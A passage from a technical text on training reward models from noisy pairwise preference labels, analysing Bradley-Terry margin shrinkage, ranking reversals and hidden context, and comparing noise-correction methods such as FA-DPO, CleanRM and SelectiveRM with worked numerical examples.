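Replacing the recorded labels with distilled ones removes the errors, but it also removes the information about how much better one response is than the other. The Bradley-Terry model estimates this margin from how often raters choose the worse response. If a always beats b, no finite lead d minimises the loss, as noted under Theorem 1, and the loss is the same function of d whether the true margin is 0.2 or 4. A dataset of consistent labels has the same problem, because doubling every score in a correct ranking always lowers the loss.

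The sizes then depend on how training stops. Under plain gradient descent on a single comparison, d grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to d. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. With this penalty and two responses, d is 2.1 at λ = 0.1, 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001, whatever the true margin. The same difficulty arises in studies of animal behaviour, where, according to *Lower Bounds on the Bayes Risk of the Bayesian BTL Model* (2017), maximum-likelihood scores often fail to converge to finite values and researchers use Bayesian priors to keep them finite.

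When raters disagree, their votes limit the scores, because each vote for the worse response penalises a large lead for the better one. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) describe this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* as an implicit limit on the size of the scores. But Sun and colleagues point out that reward-modelling datasets typically compare each response only once. A network flexible enough to fit each of those votes individually can push the scores apart without limit, even when the vote is wrong.

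Limiting the scores can also change their order, even when every label is correct. The following numbers fit a construction by Hollender and Kraiczy in which the score is a weighted sum of two features:

| Response | Features | True score, weights (0.5, 1) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Best | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Middle | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Worst | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The fit uses all three correct labels but limits the length of the weight vector to 1. The best-fitting weights are then about (1.00, 0.06), which rank the middle response below the worst. Two of the three comparisons involve the best response, and the first feature separates it from both of the others, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. Raising the limit above about 4.3 restores the correct order. A developer with perfect distilled labels could therefore still get a wrong ranking by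 regularising too strongly or stopping too early.

### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Recorded votes can produce a wrong ranking without any limit on the scores. Suppose that a is truly better than b, and b better than c. A dataset compares all three pairs equally often, with many votes on each:

| Comparison | Recorded win rate | Win rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---:|---:|
| a over b | 0.55 | 0.41 |
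| a over c | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| b over c | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Every majority is right, yet the Bradley-Terry fit puts b first. Its scores are 1.43 for b, 1.06 for a and 0 for c.

This happens because the loss reaches its minimum when each response's predicted wins, summed over its opponents, equal its recorded wins. With equal numbers of comparisons, a response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the ranking follows total wins. Here a has 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.15, b has 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40, and c has 0.45. The fit therefore scores b above a, because b's wide margin over c outweighs a's narrow margins over both of the others.

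If the better response is always the correct label, the flip rates are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.05. These rates satisfy the bounded-noise condition and the stricter Massart condition, and an unrestricted classifier would get all three comparisons right. However, reward scores do not meet Theorem 1's requirement that the function class contain the best function, which is the one that minimises the loss. That function assigns the three comparisons log-odds of 0.20, 0.41 and 2.94. Scores can put the responses in the correct order but cannot reproduce these log-odds, because a's lead over c would have to be 0.20 + 2.94 rather than 0.41.

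This noise is not boundary-consistent. The margin between a and c is the largest of the three, so raters should err least when comparing them, but they err far more often than when comparing b and c. That could happen if a's advantage lies in something few raters check, like the lease amendment on page 38.

Distilled labels would correct the order, since *a* would win both its comparisons outright. But with both caps at 0.45, Cheng and colleagues' rule would collect only the comparison of *b* with *c*, so experts would have to label both of *a*'s comparisons.

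### Borda count and hidden context

Pitis and colleagues said that the Bradley-Terry approach implicitly ranks responses by average win rate, or Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the penalised Bradley-Terry fit always ranks them this way if the dataset samples all pairs equally and the scores are unrestricted. They use the result to study hidden context, which is anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including who the rater is, which instructions the rater followed and any mistakes the rater makes.

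Their positive result is that the ranking matches the order of average utility if hidden context adds an independent disturbance to each response, drawn from the same distribution, which can have almost any shape. Ordinary carelessness might roughly meet this condition, but a bias toward long answers would not, because it affects some responses more than others.

They also prove that the ranking can be wrong even if the majority favours the response with the higher average utility in every pair, as in the example above. For any deterministic method that learns from such comparisons, some hidden context makes it rank responses wrongly, however much data it has.

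Their simulation shows how large the error can be. The responses are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, the utility is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss, so the average utility still equals the number. The response numbered 1 has the highest average utility, but it beats each response below 0.8 only half the time. Its Borda count is 0.55, the same as that of the response numbered 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

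Whether such a ranking is a mistake depends on the definition of the correct label. The win rates of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.95 could come from raters who make no errors at all:

| Share of raters | Their ranking |
|---:|---|
| 55% | a, b, c |
| 35% | b, c, a |
| 5% | b, a, c |
| 5% | c, b, a |

Nobody ranks b last, while 40% rank a last, so putting b first is a reasonable compromise. It is an error only if the developer has decided that the majority's judgement of each pair is correct, or that a is better for some other reason.

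Siththaranjan and colleagues found the effects of such averaging in HH-RLHF, where some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On pairs of answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content, a reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness judgements. They also trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, which can reveal where hidden context matters. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution instead of its average reduced one model's failure rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

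### Errors only on close comparisons

Boundary-consistent noise rules out the first example, but not every reversal. Let the true rewards be 1.0 for a, 0.9 for b, 0.5 for a middling response m, and 0 for c. Raters err at the rate 0.45 · exp(−|margin|), the same in both directions. The dataset compares a with m, m with c, and b with c.

| Comparison | True margin | Recorded win rate | Fitted margin |
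|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a over m | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.223 |
| m over c | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.223 |
| b over c | 0.9 | 0.634 | 0.548 |

The fit puts a 0.447 above c and b 0.548 above c, so b ranks first although a is truly better. This happens because the fit places a using two small score gaps, each of which it shrinks by 55%, and b using one large gap, which it shrinks by only 39%.

The scores reproduce all three win rates exactly, so neither collecting more votes on the same pairs nor testing on held-out votes would reveal the mistake. Menon and colleagues' guarantee for boundary-consistent noise still holds, because it concerns the order of comparisons. The votes correctly show that b against c is the clearest of the three, but not how a compares with b.

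A round robin, in which every response meets every other equally often, prevents this reversal if the recorded win rate always rises with the margin, as it does here. Because a is better than b, it has a larger margin over every other opponent and therefore a higher win rate. It also wins more than half of its comparisons with b. Its total wins must then be higher (here 1.715, against 1.668 for b), and in a round robin the fitted scores rank responses by total wins.

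InstructGPT's rankings compare every pair of responses to each prompt. A dataset with one comparison per prompt lacks this protection, and the scores of its responses are linked only through features that the network has learned to share between them. A developer may not need to compare every pair, though. In the example, adding an equal number of votes between a and c raises a to 0.57, just above b.

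*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proposes a measure, called connectivity, of how well the compared pairs tie scores together. Connectivity is low when two scoring functions could agree on all the compared pairs and still differ widely elsewhere. The paper reports results for simple reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested on UltraFeedback. SHP had the highest connectivity to the test data and gave 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for HH-RLHF, whose connectivity was much lower. The two datasets also cover different subjects, so connectivity may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

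### When the scoring function is too simple

The round-robin argument assumes that each response can have any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study reward models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss can produce a model that ranks one response above another when every rater prefers the second, even if every pair is compared equally often.

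Hollender and Kraiczy extend this result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with bounded weights. Their polynomial construction places two responses very close together in feature space. All raters agree which of the two is better, but their scores barely differ, so ordering them incorrectly adds very little to the training loss. The other comparisons determine which way the scores slope at that point, and this slope can put the two responses in the wrong order. Eight responses are enough to cause this failure for a polynomial of degree two.

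These are constructed worst cases, and a fine-tuned language model is far more flexible than a small polynomial. But the mechanism is relevant to close comparisons, which have little influence on the fit even when raters judge them perfectly. Choosing the comparisons well partly helps. For linear scores, under further assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy show that the fit agrees with unanimous raters if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and have equal length. Even then, the fit can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

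*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with a linear program. Any solution agrees with the raters when they are unanimous and, if the majorities form no cycle, ranks every pair as the majority does. This would fix the first example. However, a developer would need enough votes on each pair to know its majority, and the program would enforce a wrong majority, as in the lease comparison, as strictly as a right one.

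### Asking only for the right order

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model does not need to match the true reward values. They call a model order-consistent if, for any two responses, it gives the higher score to the one with the higher true reward. Any increasing transformation of the true reward meets this requirement.

They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the recorded labels must also order most pairs correctly, provided that raters become more accurate as the margin grows. The guarantee is hard to use on noisy data. If a model disagrees with a share x of the recorded labels, the most favourable choice of constants in their bound gives

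share of pairs ordered correctly ≥ 1 − 4√x − κ,

where κ is the share of comparisons on which raters fall short of a required accuracy. The bound beats a coin toss only if x is below 1/64, or about 1.6%. At that point the required accuracy is about 97%. Not even a perfect reward model could match 98.4% of new labels from raters who make mistakes on 5% of comparisons, and a dataset with many close comparisons would have a large κ.

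Their proposed alternative to Bradley-Terry is to label each response separately as a winner or loser, train an ordinary classifier on those labels and use its log-odds as the score. They tested both methods on 40,000 simulated comparisons, labeled by another reward model with error rates from 5% to 38%, and used each trained model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifier's performance fell less than Bradley-Terry's as errors increased, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

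This classifier would not fix the problem in either example. It estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it happened to meet, which is 57.5% for a and 70% for b in the first example, and 55.6% and 63.4% in the second, so it would rank b first both times. The simulated raters' errors depended only on the margin, so the experiments also did not test comparisons that are hard to judge despite a large difference in quality.

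### Learning the curve from the votes

Another remedy is to keep the scores but drop the assumption that win rates follow the logistic curve. If errors depend only on the margin, the recorded win rate is still some function of the margin, and a method can learn that function along with the scores.

Menon and colleagues prove that if the clean posterior is u(w · x), for some weights w and an increasing curve u, then under boundary-consistent noise the noisy posterior is ū(w · x), with the same weights and a different increasing curve. For a preference comparison, x would be the difference between the two responses' features. The proof also requires that flip rates change gradually with the score.

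The Isotron algorithm fits the curve by sorting the examples by their current scores and minimising the squared error, pooling neighbours where the data violate the order. For example, equally sized groups with win rates of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.58 become 0.55, 0.60 and 0.60. On handwritten sixes and sevens with 45% of labels flipped, the Isotron reached 80.9% accuracy, against 68.7% for ridge regression, a standard linear method. With 16% flipped, the two methods did about equally well, so the extra flexibility helped only under heavy noise.

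The learned curve describes the noisy votes. Recovering the flip rates from it requires knowing the clean curve, in which case

f = (ū − u)/(1 − 2u).

At a margin of 0.5 in the running example, ū is 0.556 and u is 0.622, which gives the correct flip rate of 0.273. A developer can do this calculation by assuming that clean choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but cannot confirm that assumption from the votes.

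Learning the curve does not settle the second example by itself. The votes show that the steps from a to m and from m to c are equally long and that the step from b to c is longer, but not whether it is more than twice as long as either of the others, which decides between a and b. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) proves that the curve can be identified if the data contain enough triples of responses that are all compared with one another, covering the whole range of margins. The margins within each triple must add up, and they would not if the curve were stretched unevenly.

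If raters also compare a with c, a wins 65.5% of the time, while b beats c 63.4% of the time. This one extra comparison is enough for any increasing curve to put a above b. But the win rates are so close that ordering them correctly 95% of the time takes about 2,900 votes on each pair.

Both methods assume that one curve fits every comparison. The legal memos from the earlier example had a margin of 1 but a win rate of only 0.546, while the emails had a margin of 0.5 and a win rate of 0.610. No increasing curve passes through both points. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that it is well documented that Bradley-Terry and similar models often fit real comparison data poorly. Replacing the logistic curve helps only if the remaining errors depend on the margin alone.

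### Which uses need the sizes

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so any increasing transformation of them leaves it unchanged. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the effect as weighting each response by its reward quantile raised to the power n − 1, where the quantile is the share of the model's responses that score lower. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely as before, and the median response about 2,000 times less likely. Sun and colleagues tested their reward models with best-of-500 selection, so their results are evidence about the order of the scores and provide little evidence about their sizes.

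Reinforcement learning with a Kullback–Leibler penalty does use the sizes. As Aouad and colleagues note, the policy that maximises its objective has a simple form:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. A common shrinkage of all margins has the same effect as a larger β, so a developer can undo it by lowering β. Kallus shows that once the developer fixes the total divergence from the starting model, the best policy depends on the rewards only up to one overall scale and a separate constant for each prompt. A different scale for each prompt does change the policy.

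The memos and emails illustrate this possible effect. Suppose each pair contains the only two responses to its prompt, the two start out equally likely, and β is 0.5.

| Prompt | True margin | Fitted margin | Correct odds for the better response | Odds after training on fitted scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Legal memos | 1 | 0.19 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Emails | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

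Both orderings are correct, so best-of-n selection would not suffer. Reinforcement learning, however, hardly improves the legal memos, where the better response is worth twice as much. Lowering β enough to correct this would change the emails far too much.

Distilled labels cause the opposite distortion. For a pair with a true margin of 0.2, the correct odds are 1.5 to 1. Training on the distilled label gives odds of about 70 to 1 if λ is 0.1 and more than 100,000 to 1 if λ is 0.001.

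A developer who trusts the order of the scores but not their sizes can train on ranks instead. *BOND* (2024) proves that the best-of-n distribution also solves a penalised reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the response's quantile. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) derives a training objective that also does not depend on the scale of the scores. Either approach would treat the memos and the emails alike. That is better than neglecting the memos, but training on ranks cannot give more weight to prompts where a better answer matters more.

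## Choosing a training method for noisy comparisons

A developer who has audited a preference dataset can train on every recorded label, drop the uncertain comparisons, relabel them, or correct the loss with estimated flip rates. Each option needs different information about the raters.

### Training on everything

Ordinary training needs no flip rates, caps or expert labels. With enough data, it finds the better response in each comparison if raters err equally often in both directions and less than half the time, and if one set of scores can fit the votes.

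Plain training shrinks the margins between responses. Where the shrinkage is uneven, as in the earlier example with responses a, b, m and c, it can also rank the wrong response first. A symmetric loss guards against random flips at a constant rate, but it does not recover the margins either. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound implies that, in the worst case, other methods can gain little over plain training without information beyond the recorded labels. The main thing to check is therefore where a method gets that information.

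### Dropping and relabelling

The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues drops some comparisons and relabels others. It first estimates the noisy posterior η̃(a, b), the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b, for every comparison. A reward model already outputs such a probability, but it suits this step poorly because it scores each response separately, which forces its log-odds for a over b and b over c to add up to its log-odds for a over c. A classifier that reads both responses together doesn't have this restriction. If raters ignore the order of the responses, the developer can run the classifier on both orders and average η̃(a, b) with 1 − η̃(b, a).

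The collection rule then uses caps from an audit to replace the recorded labels beyond the cutoffs. In the earlier worked case, errors cluster on close comparisons and both caps are 0.45. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the rule labels about a third of all comparisons and leaves the rest undecided.

A developer could stop here and drop the undecided comparisons. This may hurt a reward model less than an arbitrary classifier, because a reward model uses the same scores for every comparison. If a clearly beats c and c clearly beats b, the scores also rank a above b. But two responses of nearly equal quality tend to beat and lose to the same opponents, so clear comparisons reveal little about which of them is better. Dropping undecided comparisons also removes those that are merely hard to judge, such as the two legal memos, where a wrong ordering matters more.

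Cheng and colleagues instead send a random sample of the undecided comparisons to experts, and assume the experts return the Bayes-optimal label. For preference data, this assumption is least accurate on the undecided comparisons, where the algorithm relies on it. If an expert never made a mistake and chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the expert's label in the worked case would differ from the Bayes-optimal one on about 12% of the comparisons that the rule labels automatically, but on about 35% of the undecided ones. Roughly 700 of 2,000 expert labels would therefore not be distilled examples.

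The method still converges, but it needs more expert labels. Asking experts which response most careful readers would choose, instead of which one they prefer themselves, should bring their labels closer to the Bayes-optimal ones. If the developer has decided that the response with the higher true reward is always correct, a flawless expert does satisfy the assumption.

Reweighting is easier here than in the 2020 paper because the developer chose the sample and so knows the weights without kernel mean matching. If the rule leaves 66,000 of 100,000 comparisons undecided and experts label 2,000 of them at random, each expert label should count 33 times as much as an automatically collected one. The expert labels then make up about two thirds of the total weight, so any bias the experts share has a large effect.

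The finished dataset also mixes two scales. Expert labels on undecided comparisons conflict often enough to keep the fitted margins finite, but distilled labels on clear comparisons always push the scores further apart. A reward model trained on this dataset therefore suits best-of-n selection better than reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues later used distilled examples to train a "Bayes-label transition network", which predicts how likely each possible recorded label is, given the input and its Bayes-optimal label. They used its predictions to correct the loss on the whole noisy dataset, so they didn't have to discard the undecided examples or pay experts to label them. On CIFAR-10 images with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 58.6% with ordinary training to 72.0%. On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, it rose from 68.9% to 73.3%.

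The network has to extrapolate from clear examples to unclear ones, which would be harder with preference data. With caps of 0.45, the rule collects a comparison only if fewer than 27.5% of its recorded labels contradict the label the rule assigns. In the worked case, 49% of recorded labels contradict the Bayes-optimal one at a margin of 0.2, so the network would have to predict far heavier noise than any in its training examples. In the image experiments, Yang and colleagues set the cap to 0.3 by hand, although they had generated noise with a bound of 0.6. The method evidently tolerated that mismatch on images, but it could fail on close comparisons.

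### FA-DPO: correcting the likelihood

Xu and colleagues keep every recorded label and change the probability that the model assigns to it. Their method, Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO), builds on DPO, in which the language model supplies its own reward: β times the log of how much more probable a response has become since the start of training. Let p be the resulting Bradley-Terry probability that the recorded choice is the truly preferred response, and let ε be the comparison's flip rate. By the earlier formula for the noisy posterior with equal flip rates, the recorded choice has probability

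p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p),

and the loss is −log p̃.

To see what the correction does in training, differentiate the loss with respect to the reward difference. The derivative of p̃ with respect to p is 1 − 2ε, and that of p with respect to the difference is p(1 − p). A recorded choice therefore pushes the reward difference in its favour with weight

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p)/p̃.

Ordinary DPO uses the weight 1 − p. The corrected weight is the amount by which the recorded choice raises the probability that its response is truly preferred. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises from p to (1 − ε)p/p̃. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the probability rises to 0.31, so the corrected weight is 0.21. DPO treats the recorded choice as certainly correct and uses a weight of 0.9. FA-DPO thus limits the damage from a wrong label when the model already ranks the two responses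 correctly.

Xu and colleagues compare their method with two earlier corrections that use a constant flip rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the labels and has the weight 1 − p − ε. Robust DPO (rDPO) removes the bias from the average loss and has the weight 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε). The table uses a flip rate of 0.2. Its last column shows the probability that each method, given unlimited votes, would fit to a comparison with a clean posterior of 0.8.

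| Method | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Fitted probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.80 |
| FA-DPO | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

cDPO shrinks the preference a second time instead of restoring it, which may protect against overfitting but does not undo the flips. rDPO and FA-DPO both recover 0.8, but the weight in rDPO never falls to zero, however well the model already fits the label.

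FA-DPO also repairs the ranking of a, b, m and c when it uses the correct flip rate for each comparison. The margins of a and b over c then return to 1.0 and 0.9. A constant rate is not enough. Applying the average of the three flip rates, 24%, to every comparison gives margins of 0.88 for a and 1.15 for b, which still puts b first.

The guarantee for FA-DPO, Theorem 4.3, states that the parameters minimising the corrected loss on noisy data also minimise the ordinary loss on clean data. It assumes that every comparison's flip rate is known, and its proof requires that none equal one half. Xu and colleagues estimate the flip rates with a logistic regression on the features described earlier, but the convergence result for that regression assumes that the true preference probabilities are known. Neither result covers training both models together, when the flip rates and the preference probabilities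 must both be estimated.

Flip rates are also hard to estimate from close comparisons. At an exact tie p is one half, so p̃ is one half whatever the flip rate, and the votes carry no information about it. The proof that the regression converges therefore assumes that every preference probability stays at least a fixed distance from one half. In the worked case, one label at a margin of 2 carries about a hundred times as much information about its flip rate as one at a margin of 0.2. A developer would therefore estimate the flip rates on close comparisons mostly by extrapolating from clear ones, as with the Bayes-label network.

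A model with every preference reversed can also fit the data equally well if the flip-rate model can represent both ε and 1 − ε, because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves p̃ unchanged. Xu and colleagues begin with a warm-up period of ordinary DPO, which should favour the right solution if most labels are correct. In their experiments with 20% of labels flipped in HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's preference data, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and between 97% and 99% with it.

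### What the FA-DPO experiments test

The main experiments used the small language model Pythia-1B and the UltraFeedback dataset. The table shows how often each trained model gave the higher implicit reward to the response labelled as better in a clean test set.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 68.22% | 67.20% | 70.13% | 73.05% |
| 10% | 61.77% | 62.57% | 65.90% | 67.20% |
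| 20% | 58.63% | 59.00% | 61.70% | 69.77% |
| 30% | 55.43% | 56.67% | 56.87% | 70.97% |
| 40% | 51.87% | 53.93% | 47.67% | 70.77% |

With 40% of the comparisons flipped, FA-DPO reached 70.77%, while DPO was barely better than chance. With Llama-3.1-8B at the same noise level, FA-DPO reached 78.87% and DPO reached 64.96%.

However, the noise in these experiments differs greatly from rater error. Before flipping any labels, Xu and colleagues removed every comparison whose two scores differed by 0.5 or less, cutting the training set from 61,100 comparisons to 42,400. They then computed a flip score from each comparison's features and flipped the label if the score was at least 0.8, so the flip rate is 1 for some comparisons and 0 for the rest. Because the rule does not depend on which response is better, a flipped comparison has a flip rate of 1 under either of the two possible true labels.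 These rates sum to 2, which breaks the bounded-noise condition.

Labels that are always reversed contain as much information as correct ones, once a model has learned which comparisons are affected. That would explain why FA-DPO did better with 40% of the labels flipped than with 10%. If raters had flipped 40% of the labels at random, the signal would have shrunk to a fifth, and every method would have needed about 25 times as many labels. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can learn a hidden rule for reversing labels. The constant-rate methods could not represent such a rule, so their poor results don't show how well they handle random mistakes.

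The run without added flips is the most relevant to a developer with an ordinary dataset, and it was the only one that included close comparisons in training. FA-DPO's accuracy in that run was 4.8 points higher than DPO's, though the test set again excluded close comparisons. FA-DPO did not improve on the quality of DPO's generated text. When DeepSeek-V3 compared each model's responses with the starting model's, the win rate was 66.85% for FA-DPO and 67.00% for DPO.

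### CleanRM: flip rates from a few clean labels

CleanRM, which Pan and colleagues published in October 2026, gets its extra information from a small set of clean labels, equal to 5% of the training data in the experiments. It estimates both flip rates for every example, so unlike FA-DPO, it can represent raters who err towards longer responses. Pan and colleagues developed it for ratings of single responses, but its formulas also apply to comparisons if ρ₊ and ρ₋ replace their two rates.

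A network first predicts ρ₊ and ρ₋ for each noisy example. Writing the recorded label as r = 1 or 0, CleanRM converts it into a recovered preference,

(r − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

In the first example, with the short and padded responses, the noise rates were 0.3 and 0.1. A vote for the short response becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a vote for the padded one becomes −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17. Both values fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but the average over 58 votes for the short response and 42 for the padded one is 0.8, the clean posterior.

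CleanRM then compares the recovered preferences with the clean labels by optimal transport, which moves one distribution's mass onto another with the smallest total mismatch. The mismatch between a noisy example and a clean one is larger if their texts differ in meaning or if the recovered preference differs from the clean label. Training adjusts the predicted rates to minimize the total mismatch, so that recovered preferences resemble the clean labels of similar examples.

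Pan and colleagues prove that the estimated rates converge to the true ones if this matching succeeds and clean labels of both kinds occur near every example. The second condition is natural for close comparisons, where clean labels vary, but it fails for a request to move a meeting to 10 AM, where the clean label is always the same. This condition is nearly the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' Assumption 2, which holds only if clean labels are deterministic.

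Fortunately, the rates do not have to be exactly right. With ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ for the losses when the label is +1 and −1, the corrected loss is

- for a recorded +1: ((1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋);
- for a recorded −1: ((1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

Averaging over the recorded votes gives η̂ℓ₊ + (1 − η̂)ℓ₋, where η̂ = (η̃ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) is the clean posterior that the estimated rates imply. Estimates of ρ₊ = 0.275 and ρ₋ = 0 would work as well as the true rates of 0.3 and 0.1, because both pairs turn the 58 votes into a clean posterior of 0.8.

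With the right noise rates, the correction works even where most raters are wrong. On the lease comparison, ρ₊ is 0.8 and ρ₋ is 0, so the corrected loss is 5ℓ₊ − 4ℓ₋ for a vote for the correct answer and ℓ₋ for a vote for the polished one. One fifth of the votes go to the correct answer and four fifths to the polished one, so the expected loss is (1/5)(5ℓ₊ − 4ℓ₋) + (4/5)ℓ₋ = ℓ₊, the same as if every rater had answered correctly. The 0.8 rate cannot be estimated from the votes alone, so the clean set has to include enough comparisons like this one.

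### When the flip rates sum to nearly 1

Pan and colleagues prove that the corrected loss is unbiased if the flip rates are right and sum to less than 1 for every example, as in the bounded-noise condition. The theorem does not limit how much the loss varies from one recorded label to the next. The corrected losses for a recorded +1 and a recorded −1 differ by (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), and for the logistic loss ℓ₊ − ℓ₋ is simply −d, where d is the score difference. If the clean label is +1, flips therefore give the corrected loss a variance of

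ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)d²/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)².

The table shows this variance at a score difference of 1 when the two flip rates are equal.

| Each flip rate | Sum of the rates | Variance of the corrected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 6.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 25 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 | 625 |

The average loss is 0.31 in every row. At flip rates of 0.45, the loss is −4.2 for a correct label and 5.8 for a wrong one, so a training step that samples only a few such comparisons could easily go the wrong way. Under boundary-consistent noise, the comparisons with the highest flip rates are the closest ones.

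Small errors in the estimated flip rates also matter more as the sum of the rates approaches 1. If the clean posterior is 0.8 and both flip rates are 0.45, the noisy posterior is 0.53. Correcting for noise with estimated rates of 0.47 gives a clean posterior of 1, and estimated rates of 0.48 give 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. A developer can cap the estimated sum at, say, 0.8, which makes the loss steadier but adds some bias.

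The corrected loss also has no minimum when a network can fit each label separately. For a recorded +1, it falls without limit as the score difference grows, because it subtracts a multiple of ℓ₋. rDPO's loss has the same defect, which may have contributed to its below-chance result when 40% of labels were flipped. The FA-DPO loss cannot fall below −log(1 − ε) when ε is below one half, so it is safer for datasets with one vote per comparison.

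Pan and colleagues nevertheless found that the unbiased loss did better than a likelihood correction of the FA-DPO kind. With the same method of estimating noise rates, the model trained with the unbiased loss explained 34.3% of the variance in the clean HelpSteer labels, compared with 23.2% for the likelihood correction. But they trained only a small network on top of a language model, with early stopping, which limits how closely it can fit individual labels. They also varied the noise rates only up to 0.2 in each direction, so the sum of the two rates never exceeded 0.4.

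### SelectiveRM: leaving inconsistent labels out

SelectiveRM (Pan et al., ICML 2026) uses optimal transport to filter data without clean labels. It matches recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, with a larger penalty if the texts differ in meaning or the label contradicts the prediction. Unlike ordinary transport, which has to match every example, SelectiveRM's partial transport matches only a chosen share κ and leaves out the examples with the largest penalties. Training then minimises the loss on the matched examples.

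Pan and colleagues set κ to 1 minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, using datasets to which they had added the noise themselves. By the Cleanlab estimates discussed earlier, the same rule would discard almost half of SHP.

Their Theorem 3.4 bounds the clean loss on the selected examples by the transport cost plus a term for their remaining label errors. It gives no guarantee for the discarded examples, so it leaves the same gap as Cheng and colleagues' automatic collection. The bound shrinks as κ falls, partly because both sides then sum over fewer examples. At κ = 0 both would be zero even though the model would have learned nothing. The proof also assumes a symmetric, bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the cross-entropy loss used in training has none of these properties.

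The filter works best when errors are isolated. Pan and colleagues describe the noise in their experiments with one flip rate per label, 20% in the main test, so a flipped label usually contradicted the labels of similar examples. Raters who share a weakness tend to make similar mistakes. If they chose the polished but wrong answer across a group of lease questions, SelectiveRM would tend to keep those labels and discard the few correct ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise resembles the systematic patterns in clean data.

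With comparisons, the filter could also exaggerate preferences. Suppose error-free votes on a group of similar comparisons split 70:30, and the filter removes the 20% of labels that fit worst, all of them minority votes. The remaining votes split 70:10, which raises the fitted margin from 0.85 to 1.95.

### What changes with ratings of single responses

The CleanRM paper tests both methods with flip rates that depend on an earlier reward model's predictions. Pan and colleagues turned ratings of single responses into high or low labels and measured R², the share of variance in the clean test labels that the trained model's predictions explain.

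| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all examples | Yes | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM did best among the methods that don't use clean labels. The gap between the two versions of CleanRM is good evidence that noise rates should be allowed to vary from example to example, at least when the actual noise varies that way.

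A developer with comparisons should expect a smaller gain than these results show. The reported R² values and squared errors imply that about nine in ten HelpSteer test labels have the same value. If raters flipped 20% of labels in both directions, that value's share of the training data would fall from 90% to 74%. A model that learned only this overall share would have an R² of −0.28, so plain training's negative R² does not necessarily mean that it ranked responses badly. Comparisons in random order do not have this problem, because each of the two possible labels is correct half the time and flips leave their shares unchanged.

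R² also penalises shrinkage, which does not matter to a developer who needs only the order of the scores. On the same data, a model that separated the two kinds of response perfectly but predicted 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0 would have an R² of only 0.56.

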